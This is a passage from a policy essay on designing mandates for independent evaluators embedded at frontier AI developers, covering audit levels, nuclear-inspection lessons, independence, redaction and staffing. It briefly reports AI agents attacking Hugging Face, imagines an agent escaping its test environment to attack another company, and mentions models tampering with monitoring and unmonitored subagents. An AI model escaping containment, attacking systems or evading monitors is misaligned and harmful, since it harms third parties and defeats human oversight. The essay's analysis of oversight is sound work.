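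| AAL-3 | Several years | The internals of all models, any system or decision, internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

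The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that serious investment starts soon. At these prices, auditing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI once each at AAL-2 might cost $5 million or somewhat more. That is a small part of what METR alone has raised, so the shortage of auditors would probably matter more than the cost.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Since October 2026, METR has had much of the access at Anthropic that AAL-2 calls for, but only there and by Anthropic's invitation.

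Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations. To improve the quality of audits, funders would pay for independent studies of how good they are, and governments would set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. To increase the supply of auditors, the paper proposes legal protection for audits done in good faith and an accreditation scheme that could also train academics to do some of the work.

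To persuade companies to take part, the paper also recommends that governments quickly decide whether insurers may exclude harms caused by AI from their policies, and that they require audits before buying AI services, especially for health and defence. Its last two recommendations are to fund research into the technology that AAL-3 and AAL-4 need, and to run early pilots of both. The paper discusses a law requiring audits but does not recommend a particular one. It also leaves open which safety standards such a law should use beyond the companies' own policies and existing regulations, which contain few.

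Even this plan would start small in some respects. It would begin with the shallower audits and rely at first on buyers and insurers. Its auditors could recommend corrections but could not stop a training run. The plan is broad mainly in the risks it covers and in having auditors examine the whole company, and the argument about blind spots supports this kind of breadth best.

### Blind spots

An evaluator can be right about everything it examined and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, a developer's main product may be well controlled while an internal research model is not. The developer may give a model new tools after an evaluator has tested it. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and a company may protect its public service but leave its model weights poorly guarded. Evaluators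 also tend to examine what is easiest to see, and the danger may be elsewhere.

International nuclear inspectors made this kind of mistake in Iraq. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs what went wrong and how governments responded. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The standard inspection agreement, which the agency's board approved in 1971, covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. But on routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points inside facilities the country had declared.

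Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Al Tuwaitha research centre. In other buildings on the same site, some next to those inspectors visited, its scientists separated plutonium and experimented with enriching uranium. Iraq also had larger secret plants elsewhere, some working and some unfinished. It properly declared the uranium ore concentrate it bought from Niger and Portugal and did not misuse it. But it also produced more than 100 tons of its own concentrate, which the agreement did not require it to report. The inspectors learned the programme's size only after the 1991 Gulf War, when a UN Security Council resolution gave them much greater powers.

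In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries could add to their existing safeguards agreements. Countries that adopt it give inspectors information about their whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and about some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a declared site and can seek access elsewhere in the country to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

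Iraq's original agreement was broad on paper, although the case is usually cited as a warning against narrow mandates. During the negotiations, governments had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material a country reported. But routine access, the information inspectors received and the agency's own habits were all narrow. A mandate to assess "the whole company" would fail in the same way if evaluators could routinely see only the models and staff the company had selected.

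The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Nuclear material is physical, so inspectors can weigh it, seal it and look for traces of it, whereas a model is a file that someone can copy onto a portable drive. Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but auditors cannot yet track it nearly as well. Iraq was also deliberately hiding a weapons programme, but OpenAI, as far as anyone knows, did not realise that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. An evaluator who relies on a company's own account may therefore miss a danger that the company has missed, even if the company is honest. Finally, Iraq was a sovereign state, whereas a company is under a national government that can order it to open its records.

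Supporters of a narrow start can reply that every scope leaves something out, and that a small team told to examine everything will examine most of it badly. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that the AI auditing researcher Deb Raji, speaking at a workshop that year, called for audits that have clear targets but also cover entire systems, including the people and institutions around the software. A mandate can do both by listing a few things that evaluators must examine each year and letting them follow the evidence anywhere else in the company. That freedom would have mattered in the Hugging Face inquiry, whose terms excluded training and safeguards. The argument for a broader start therefore holds against limits on what evaluators may examine and access, but not against a short list of required tasks.

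### False assurance

People may read a narrow finding as a general clearance. Financial auditors call this problem the "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues note that the gap has persisted despite decades of experience and major reforms.

AI companies could easily make a narrow finding sound broader. An AAL-1 report might say that in three weeks of testing, auditors found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company could then advertise the model as "independently tested for safety". If the model later caused serious harm, people might also lose trust in careful companies and honest evaluators. After the 2008 contaminated milk scandal in China, for example, distrust spread from one company to others and lasted for years.

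The natural remedy is to make evaluators state what they did not examine. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list the risks and types of information it leaves out, explain why, and state its assurance level. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditing standards allow. A finding would also expire when something important changed, such as the model's safeguards.

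Nuclear inspectors already fit their conclusions to their access. In 2024, 137 countries had both the standard agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. None of these countries failed its inspection, but a reader can tell which ones the agency could vouch for more fully.

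The same figures show that wider access does not quickly produce wider assurance. In a 2026 statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union still counted 75 countries with the fuller conclusion and said that evaluation was continuing for 63 others. Evaluators with a broad AI mandate would probably also produce limited findings in their first years.

Careful wording helps officials, insurers and journalists who read the report, but not everyone who sees the advertisement will do so. Rules could require the company to repeat the exclusions whenever it cites the result, or to publish only a summary that the evaluator confirms is fair. The risk of false assurance is a good reason to demand honest reports, but a broader mandate would not remove that risk and might increase it, because a clean report on a whole company sounds much more like a guarantee than one on a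 single model. Enron's auditors covered the whole company, and their clean reports still gave investors false assurance.

### Dependence between powers

A mandate that grants only the power to investigate incidents, assess safety or order an emergency halt may give an evaluator a power it can't use. Someone who can order a halt needs to know what is happening now. An investigator needs to know what normal behavior is, because a transcript of agents sharing files on a message board means little to someone who doesn't know whether the agents are supposed to share them. Safety assessors need a record of past incidents to decide where to look.

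The IAEA's experience shows how this can happen. Its standard agreement let it request a "special inspection" of places outside its routine access. This was close to the power it needed in Iraq, and before the Gulf War at least one government suspected the secret plant at Al Tarmiya. But Rosenthal and colleagues doubt the agency could have acted on a tip about it. People had come to see special inspections as confrontational, and the director would have needed much stronger evidence to request one.

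In North Korea the agency had that evidence. The country told inspectors in 1992 that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one operation, but samples from its equipment indicated several operations. American satellite images then showed two undeclared structures that looked like disguised stores of nuclear waste. The agency requested a special inspection, its board demanded one, and when North Korea refused, the board reported the country to the Security Council. The agency had the same legal power as in Iraq, but in North Korea its routine work and outside information gave it a reason to use it.

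North Korea still didn't let the inspectors in, so good information did not make up for weak enforcement. But the agency had detected the false declaration without the wider access of the Additional Protocol, partly because the suspicious activities were at or next to declared facilities. This counts against the strongest claims about blind spots, because it shows that narrow access can work when the evidence happens to be near places inspectors already visit.

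The best reply in favor of a limited start is that evaluators can have broad access but few powers, as in Leicht's plan. The power to order a halt is also hard to use well without continuous assessment, but evaluators can assess a company for years without that power. They might even learn more without it, because employees may speak less freely to someone who can shut down their project.

The jobs don't have to belong to one organisation either. AI evaluators could divide the work, much as US crash investigators and aviation regulators do, if the mandate let them share evidence securely. The argument from dependence is therefore convincing against a halt power with no source of live information, or an investigation team that first sees the company after an accident. It shows that each power in a first mandate needs the right information, but not that the mandate must contain every power.

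### Lock-in

The first terms that evaluators and companies agree on may become the norm, because companies organise their work around them, later agreements repeat them, and anyone who asks for more seems to be breaking a settled bargain. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that early norms can act as "soft law" and shape what later overseers can realistically demand.

Leicht is less concerned, arguing that none of his short-term measures commits the country to a particular long-term system, which can be debated later. He is right that a phone call from the White House creates no legal precedent, but customs can persist without legal precedent.

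The history of nuclear inspection gives considerable support to the worry about lock-in. The compromises of 1971 left gaps in the standard agreement, and the political pressures behind them later led the International Atomic Energy Agency to use less authority than the text allowed. Its board approved the Additional Protocol only after more than 25 years, a war and the discovery of a weapons programme, and the new text was still a compromise. The agency had once proposed that countries report both imports and exports of sensitive equipment and that it verify the reports, but the protocol requires reports only on exports and sets up no systematic checks.

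Countries could also decline the Additional Protocol. In 2024, 45 of the 182 countries with the standard agreement still had no protocol in force. Brazil has opposed making the voluntary protocol the standard for inspections, according to the disarmament site Hiroshima for Peace. An AI developer could similarly insist that anything beyond its first agreement is voluntary.

Other industries are better evidence that narrow mandates can grow. The US began certifying some aspects of aviation in 1926, with the support of industry leaders who thought safety would help aircraft sell, and tightened its standards after serious accidents, including a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. It began requiring approval of drugs before sale after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and added rules on whether drugs work after the thalidomide disaster. However, the major expansions in both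 industries followed deaths, so these examples are a weak argument for starting narrow if an AI mandate would also grow only after a disaster.

Some expansions have been easier. In 1992 the IAEA used its existing authority to change the deadline for countries to report the designs of new nuclear facilities. AI evaluators have gained better publication rights since METR's early work on GPT-4, though no law required this. But Anthropic and OpenAI now offer very different terms, and a company that grants a right voluntarily can withdraw it in the next contract.

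A narrow start may also be necessary to have any system at all. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that some of the early limits on nuclear inspection were essential for a coherent and affordable system, although advances in technology later weakened the reasons for them. A broad mandate can make mistakes hard to undo too. If the first law let companies choose and pay their own auditors, the resulting audit businesses would have a strong incentive to defend that arrangement.

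The usual answer to concerns about lock-in is to schedule reviews and include expansion triggers, which are conditions set in advance that widen the mandate when met. These would help only if the mandate could expand without new consent from the companies. The Additional Protocol, which expanded nuclear inspections, needed each country's agreement, so its coverage is still incomplete. Lock-in is the most serious objection to an open-ended voluntary pilot, but it is a much weaker objection to a narrow law that specifies when and how it will change.

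### Speed

AI capabilities can change within months, while standards usually take years, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "temporal mismatch". A staged mandate may therefore always be designed for the previous generation of models. If each stage took a year to try, study and revise, a power planned for the third stage would arrive after two years. Leicht generally favours "muddling through", or reacting to each new system as it appears, but he says this approach requires time between surprises and that the government is running out of it.

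A broad mandate could arrive even later, since the FRONTIER Act's verifiers could not start work until well after Congress passed the bill. Auditors also need time to develop methods. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3, the first level at which auditors could examine any part of a company, might be possible in early 2027 at the earliest, and a law requiring it immediately would not make it available.

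A drafter can reduce the delay by putting broad aims in the law and leaving the detailed methods to a body that can revise them quickly. The paper recommends this approach, which US regulators already use for financial audits. It would let evaluators adopt a new test without waiting for Congress, though Congress would still have to pass the original law.

Whether to start narrow depends partly on how much a narrow mandate would delay a broad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broad mandate would take 18 months to come into force and would then catch 90% of dangerous events, while a narrow one could start now and catch 40%. If dangerous events are equally common in every month, starting narrow would catch 7.2 months' worth of them (40% of 18) before the broad mandate could have begun. But for each month of delay to the broad mandate, it would miss half a month's worth that the broad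 mandate would have caught (90% minus 40%). Starting narrow therefore catches more events overall if it delays the broad mandate by less than 14.4 months.

More generally, starting narrow is better when *d* < *mn* / (*w*(*b* − *n*)). Here *d* is the extra delay to the broad mandate, *m* is how long the broad mandate would otherwise take, *n* and *b* are the shares of dangerous events that the narrow and broad mandates catch, and *w* is how many times as common dangerous events become after *m* months. If they become twice as common, the acceptable delay in the example falls from 14.4 months to 7.2. People who expect rapid progress should therefore be quicker to accept oversight now, but less willing to let it delay the broad mandate.

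Nobody knows how long the delay would be. A limited arrangement could persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or it could train the people and produce the evidence that a broader law needs. The White House accord is early, weak evidence. Two months after six companies signed it, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were still rewriting their bill, though the accord may have made the bill seem less urgent to colleagues whose votes they needed.

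## Drafting a first mandate that can grow

Whether a narrow mandate stays narrow depends largely on what its original text says about when the evaluator's powers widen, who decides, and what happens if the developer refuses. These clauses do little if nobody can enforce them or the evaluator isn't independent enough to use them, so the drafter has to settle the legal route to enforcement and the evaluator's independence first.

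### The legal route

Leicht would start with a phone call from the White House and eventually move to a statute. The steps in between differ in whom they bind and how easy they are to end.

| Route | Whom it binds | What it can compel | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Nobody | Nothing, though a company may fear the consequences of refusing | Officials lose interest or leave office |
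| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nobody, in law | Nothing, beyond the embarrassment of breaking a written promise | Either side walks away |
| Contract between government and evaluator | Those two | The evaluator's work, but no access to any developer | The agency stops paying |
| Contract between developer and evaluator | Those two | Whatever the developer has signed, through a court or arbitrator | The term runs out, or one side uses a termination clause |
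| Industry self-regulatory body | Its members | Compliance with its rules, on pain of fines or expulsion | A member leaves, unless the law requires membership |
| Statute | Every developer it covers | Access, records and testimony, backed by penalties | Repeal, an expiry date, a court ruling or lack of funds |

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in memoranda to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. A new administration renamed the institute CAISI the following year, and both companies kept working with it. A memorandum can evidently survive a change of government if both sides still want it, but it gives them little to rely on if they fall out. The memoranda Leicht has in mind would be between evaluators and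 government departments, so the developers would not have promised anything.

Leicht also mentions Other Transaction Authority, which lets some agencies sign agreements outside the usual procurement rules. These agreements could bring evaluators steady money and closer cooperation on security quite quickly, but they would not give evaluators access to a developer's offices. The government could require that access in its contracts to buy AI services, although a developer could still refuse by giving up the sale.

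A contract between the developer and the evaluator is the strongest route available without a new law, but it is hard to enforce in court. An evaluator denied access to a training run has lost very little money, so a court might award it very little, and the run would finish before the case was decided. The contract should therefore name an arbitrator who can order access within days. It should also let someone else enforce it, such as a government department or the fund that pays the evaluator, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back will hesitate to sue the developer.

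A self-regulatory body would write common rules for the whole industry. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA can discipline its members effectively because federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels loses much of its business. By contrast, an AI developer that disliked a ruling could resign from the AI body. Leicht reports that many observers expect such a body not to form or to be fairly ineffective, partly because members who are sceptical about safety would weaken its standards. He still thinks it could designate evaluators and agree on standards for them until Congress acts.

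Only a statute can bind a developer that won't agree to outside evaluation. Leicht suggests taking much of the FRONTIER Act's language and attaching it to a bill with better political prospects, such as an unpublished draft by Senators Thune and Klobuchar. Without waiting for a law, a willing developer can sign a contract with an evaluator and a short memorandum with the government on which official receives urgent warnings. The contract should state that a later law may add to the evaluator's rights, and that neither side will cite the contract as a reason for the law to require less. That last promise would be hard to enforce against a company's lobbyists, but breaking it would embarrass the company.

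### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluator

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on 18 September, and by October more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories ask that frontier developers neither own nor govern the evaluators they embed. They also ask that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer, accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings, keep full editorial control, and disclose their conflicts of interest.

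On the same day, Anthropic announced that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, Tom's Guide reported, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because, it said, the work is important and urgent and there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In the long term, it wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC.

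These reasons explain the payment better than they explain the choice of partner. The letter does not forbid a developer to pay its evaluator, so long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and nothing public suggests that Accenture's does. The joint business group is the problem, because it is probably worth more to Accenture than the evaluation is, and a harsh report could damage it. Accenture does offer size, which the nonprofits lack. But Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, and if Faculty publishes a mild report, readers will not know whether Anthropic is careful or Accenture is protecting a partnership.

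Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it depends on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". A developer may also want to buy its evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it one of its four assessors. Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but a company that evaluates a possible buyer has a conflict of interest.

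Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the conflicts go much further because the forum's twelve member organisations share staff, board members and donors with one another and with the AI industry. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence rules in the forum's AEF-1 standard also have gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His example is an invented evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money from a charity run by their father, who has invested in the developer, and receives a job offer from his sister halfway through the evaluation.

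Bak-Coleman concludes that the evaluations are "clearly captured", but these facts can't establish that. Ties like these give evaluators reasons to be gentle without showing that any particular finding was softened, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey in May was not gentle. His list is still useful to a drafter because most of the gaps are easy to close. A mandate can require evaluators to disclose jobs and consulting from the past few years, any job offer as soon as it arrives, and large holdings by close relatives and major donors. Anyone with a pending offer from the developer should leave the team until they have turned it down.

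In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest two further safeguards that other industries already use. Evaluators could rotate between developers, or observe a cooling-off period before joining a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Both have drawbacks in a field this small. Rotation loses knowledge of the developer's systems, and a long wait makes evaluation a less attractive career. If an evaluation organisation has too few people to rotate, colleagues outside the developer can regularly review the embedded team's findings. Charnock and colleagues also warn against excluding everyone who has had ties to a developer, since few qualified people would be left.

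The best protection is to keep the developer from choosing, paying or dismissing its own evaluator. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their research spending, and an independent panel could use the fund to appoint evaluators from an approved list. The panel would need a standard for who belongs on the list. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces the report of a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. A developer could object to an appointment for a stated reason, such as a security concern. Only the panel could dismiss an evaluator, and only for a cause such as a leak or an undisclosed conflict of interest.

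No such panel or fund exists yet, but a developer that picks its own evaluator can commit to a fixed term, hand the whole fee to a third party at the start, and give up the right to end the contract over a finding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" These terms would remove that worry for the length of the contract, but the evaluator could still fear not being hired again.

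### Control over publication

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take those secrets to rivals. By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently moved on.

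Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. It kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

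The right to redact a report can give a developer nearly as much control as the right to approve it. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything that is not already public, the evaluator needs consent to publish nearly any finding from inside the company. The older practice of letting developers edit evaluators' text also persists. Tom's Guide noted that when METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic had an opportunity to edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

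A mandate should list the permitted grounds for redaction and define them narrowly. Amodei proposed four: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other parties' confidential information. Commercial sensitivity is the easiest to abuse, because a finding that a model is dangerous is also commercially sensitive. The drafter could limit it to technical details that a competitor could use, and exclude harm to the developer's reputation. The developer would have ten working days to request redactions, after which the evaluator could publish. If the two disagreed over a passage, the report would appear on time without it, and a neutral reader with access to the full text would decide whether to restore it.

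Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months, with the developer's written response to each recommendation. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part. But the company would be most likely to use it on the reports that mattered most, and readers could mistake a bare statement that an assessment took place for a clean result. A first mandate should leave the clause out, even if this means starting with fewer developers.

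METR's proposals of 14 October covered private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits, Reuters reported. According to NDTV's version of the story, METR also said that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work.

A request for private interviews conflicts with a measure that Reuters said the negotiators were discussing, under which the developer's employees would watch embedded evaluators at work. Company laptops that log what evaluators open would protect secrets nearly as well, and would let staff describe a manager's mistake without a colleague in the room. Another measure would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is a sensible precaution for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and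 OpenAI, and the public would lose the main people able to tell whether a weakness is common to both companies or one company's error.

### What employees may tell evaluators

OpenAI's attestation rule requires Apollo to have formal confirmation or independent proof before it publishes what an employee says. The rule's aim is fair, but OpenAI has no reason to confirm unflattering statements quickly.

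A few changes would keep the benefit of the rule. OpenAI would have to confirm, correct or refuse within five working days and give a reason for any refusal. The mandate would also define independent proof. If two employees separately describe the same event, the evaluator could report it as unconfirmed, without naming them. Readers could decide how much weight to give it, as they do with unnamed sources in a newspaper.

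Employees must also feel safe to speak. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three employees that autumn for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. All three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face inquiry, according to Mowshowitz, and argued that the terms of OpenAI's new pilots would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI rejected Balesni's account of a fearful workplace. It described work with independent safety organisations as a core part of its safety effort and said it was close to signing contracts with outside assessors.

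The public evidence does not show whether the employees broke a reasonable rule, OpenAI enforced a vague one against people whose conversations it disliked, or both. In any case, their colleagues saw people who worked with evaluators lose their jobs over how they handled information, and could not easily tell which conversations were safe.

A mandate can draw that line in advance. Any employee could discuss safety with the embedded evaluators without asking permission, either on the premises or through a channel the developer hosts but does not read. The mandate would list the few topics that remained off limits, such as legal advice and customers' data. The developer could still punish someone who took documents home or passed secrets to anyone else. An employee who suspected they had lost their job for talking to the evaluators could ask an outside reviewer to examine the evidence within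 30 days. The evaluators would keep a confidential record of contacts so that the employee could prove the conversation took place.

A contract between a developer and an evaluator does not normally give employees any rights, so it would have to say that they can enforce this part. The letter's signatories also want protection from retaliation, and Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need protection from retaliation by their own employers too. They would add a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Only a statute could extend such protections to every developer.

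### Expansion, review and expiry

An expansion trigger needs three parts: an event that both sides can recognise, a stated addition to the mandate, and a rule that the addition takes effect without new consent. If the developer has to agree again when the event occurs, the trigger is only a promise to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues suggest several events that should prompt a new assessment, including a major gain in capability, new tools or permissions for internal agents, a serious incident, and evidence that a safeguard has failed. A drafter could use the same events to widen the mandate, for example:

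- After a serious incident, the evaluators may examine the training of the models involved, and other projects that use them.
- When internal agents receive new permissions, the evaluators may test the monitoring again before the change becomes permanent.
- After two quarters of punctual reports without a leak, the evaluators get deeper technical access, such as the ability to fine-tune unreleased models.
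- If the evaluators or an outsider discover an incident that the developer knew about and did not report, they gain a standing right to search its incident logs.

The last trigger corrects a bad incentive created by the first. If developers know that each incident will widen the mandate, they have a reason to record fewer of them, so concealing an incident must have worse consequences for them than disclosing it.

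Apollo Research proposes organising embedded evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. This suits a mandate that has to grow, because each added claim is specific enough for the parties to estimate its cost. The first version might cover the claim that monitors see all agent activity, and a trigger could add the claim that training did not reward deception. But evaluators should also be able to look beyond the listed claims, because the developer will not have made a claim about a danger it hasn't noticed.

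The developer and the evaluator may disagree about whether an event that would expand the mandate has occurred. METR thought it plausible this year that Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's warning thresholds, while Anthropic's public report was more cautious. If the developer alone decides, it can postpone an expansion for months by asking for more evidence. It would be better if the evaluator's written finding widened the mandate immediately, but by only one step, while an arbitrator hears the developer's objection. Each expansion also needs more money and staff, or the evaluators will take on more work than they can do well.

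Developers will be more willing to sign if a mandate can also shrink. A routine check that finds nothing for a year could become less frequent, and access that led to a leak could be suspended until the evaluator fixes the cause. The right to investigate incidents should not shrink in this way, because an incident can still happen after a year without any.

A review date requires someone to decide what to change in the mandate, whereas an expiry date ends the mandate if nobody acts. In a voluntary contract, an expiry date favours the developer, whose bargaining position improves as the date approaches. The contract should therefore continue on its existing terms for up to six months while the parties negotiate, and any open inquiry should continue until it is finished. In a statute, an expiry date can force lawmakers to reconsider the law, but a divided Congress may let a useful law lapse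 by accident. It seems safer to let only the most intrusive powers, such as the emergency halt, expire unless Congress renews them, and to require a published review of the rest.

Refused access needs its own procedure. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the evaluator. A workable rule could require the developer to answer in writing within two working days and, if it refuses, to offer the nearest alternative, such as a supervised reading or a random sample. If the evaluator still objected, the dispute would go to the senior employee responsible for safety, and then to a body above management, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A refusal that could hide an imminent danger would go to the government. The next public report would list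 every refusal, along with the conclusions the evaluator could not reach because of it.

METR's public report on its first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March, described no procedure of this kind. METR found that the company was not monitoring subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts for itself, and Anthropic fixed the bug in less than a day. A formal rule would have added nothing there, but it would matter if a developer decided that a fix was too expensive.

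### A worked example for one developer

Suppose a large developer signs a contract like this with one evaluator. All the figures in the table are illustrative, though some are based on work evaluators did in 2026.

| Term | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Team inside the developer | 8 evaluators |
| Developer reports a suspected incident and preserves the records | Within 24 hours |
| Evaluators open an inquiry | Within 2 days of the report |
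| Provisional halt | 3 days, for one test or one group of agents |
| First public report on an incident | 30 days after the inquiry opens |
| Full report on causes and remedies | 120 days after the inquiry opens |
| Regular public reports | Every 3 months |
| First review of the mandate | After 6 months |
| Expiry | After 2 years |

Thirty days for a first report is demanding but possible. The Hugging Face investigators published 28 days after OpenAI agreed to the inquiry. The six-month review would come after two regular reports, when there would be some evidence to review and still time to correct a mistake.

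In a hypothetical case, an agent leaves its test environment on a Monday night. An automatic rule stops the test, and by Tuesday night the developer has told the evaluators and frozen the records. Two evaluators check the network logs and find on Thursday that the agent was attacking another company. They ask the arbitrator to extend the halt, which would otherwise end that night, and open an inquiry. The first report follows within 30 days. If the inquiry shows that training encouraged the behaviour, the evaluators already have the right, under the first trigger, to look at other projects that use the same model.

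Eight people, each working 200 days a year after leave and training, provide 1,600 person-days a year. The next table estimates the work the mandate would require of them.

| Work in one year | Calculation | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| One person on duty every day to read alerts | 365 × 1 | 365 |
| Full incident inquiries | 3 × 150 | 450 |
| First look at smaller incidents | 20 × 5 | 100 |
| Second checks after an alarm | 12 × 2 people × 3 days | 72 |
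| Checks that the developer kept a promise | 40 × 5 | 200 |
| Stress tests of the monitoring systems | 2 × 30 | 60 |
| Regular public reports | 4 × 40 | 160 |
| Unannounced halt drills | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Total | | 1,415 |

The 30 person-days for a stress test match the exercise at OpenAI that METR reported in October, which took two people three weeks. The best guide for a full inquiry is the Hugging Face investigation. Three people working full time for those 28 days would have put in about 60 person-days, but the investigation did not cover training, safeguards or remedies. The estimate of 150 person-days allows for covering these too, and may still be too low.

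On these assumptions the team could do the work with 185 person-days to spare, enough for one more full inquiry but not two. A team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, would have 1,200 person-days and fall 215 short. It could do the work if it ran only one full inquiry a year. This supports Jacob Krell's doubts, expressed in Global Security Mag, about how much six people can cover, at least if the same people also have to investigate incidents.

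Timing is a worse problem than the annual total. An inquiry of 150 person-days would occupy five people for six weeks. Keeping one person on duty seven days a week takes the equivalent of 1.4 full-time staff, so fewer than two of the eight would remain for everything else. Two inquiries at once would need ten people. If three inquiries a year begin at random times, each has about a 29% chance of starting within six weeks of the one before (1 − e^(−3 × 6/52)). Real incidents probably cluster more, since one discovery leads people to search for others, as it did at Anthropic. The mandate should therefore name a second organisation with five people who have already passed the developer's security checks and can join within a week.

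Night cover would also require more staff. To have an evaluator awake at all hours, the team would need three shifts a day, or 1,095 a year instead of 365. The total would rise to 2,145 person-days, which requires 11 people. But the Hugging Face attack spread within hours, so the nights need some cover. Automatic stops, with one evaluator on call by telephone, are a reasonable compromise for a first mandate, and the drills would show whether they work.

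Staffing would be a bigger obstacle than money. Even at METR's top advertised salary of $503,000, eight evaluators would cost about $4 million a year in pay. But similar teams at five developers would need 40 people, which is most of METR's staff. The mandate should therefore extend to another developer only once the evaluators have hired and trained a team for it. The government or the fund should have to pay for that training by a set date, so that the shortage doesn't become a permanent excuse for keeping the mandate narrow.

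### Signs of failure

A mandate can fail even when every party complies with it, so reviewers need to check more than whether the reports arrived on time. The table lists failures they could detect from ordinary records.

| Failure | Signs | What the mandate can provide |
|---|---|---|
| The scope shrinks | Each new agreement covers fewer models or a shorter period, or the evaluator's original proposal was much broader than the agreed work | Publish the proposed scope beside the agreed one |
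| Redactions remove the reasons for a finding | The conclusion survives, but readers can no longer tell why the evaluator reached it | A neutral reader who sees the full text and can restore passages |
| Nobody rehearses the halt power | No drill for six months, or staff cannot list every place a model is running | Unannounced drills, with the stopping times in the public report |
| Employees stop talking | Unprompted contacts fall to almost none, or staff move discussions to channels evaluators cannot read | A protected channel and outside review of disputed dismissals |
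| The evaluator grows too close to its host | Private reports are much harsher than public ones, or team members keep leaving for jobs at the developer | Cooling-off periods, and review by colleagues outside the embedded team |
| The developer under-reports incidents | Victims or journalists reveal events that are missing from the log | Wider rights to search the logs |
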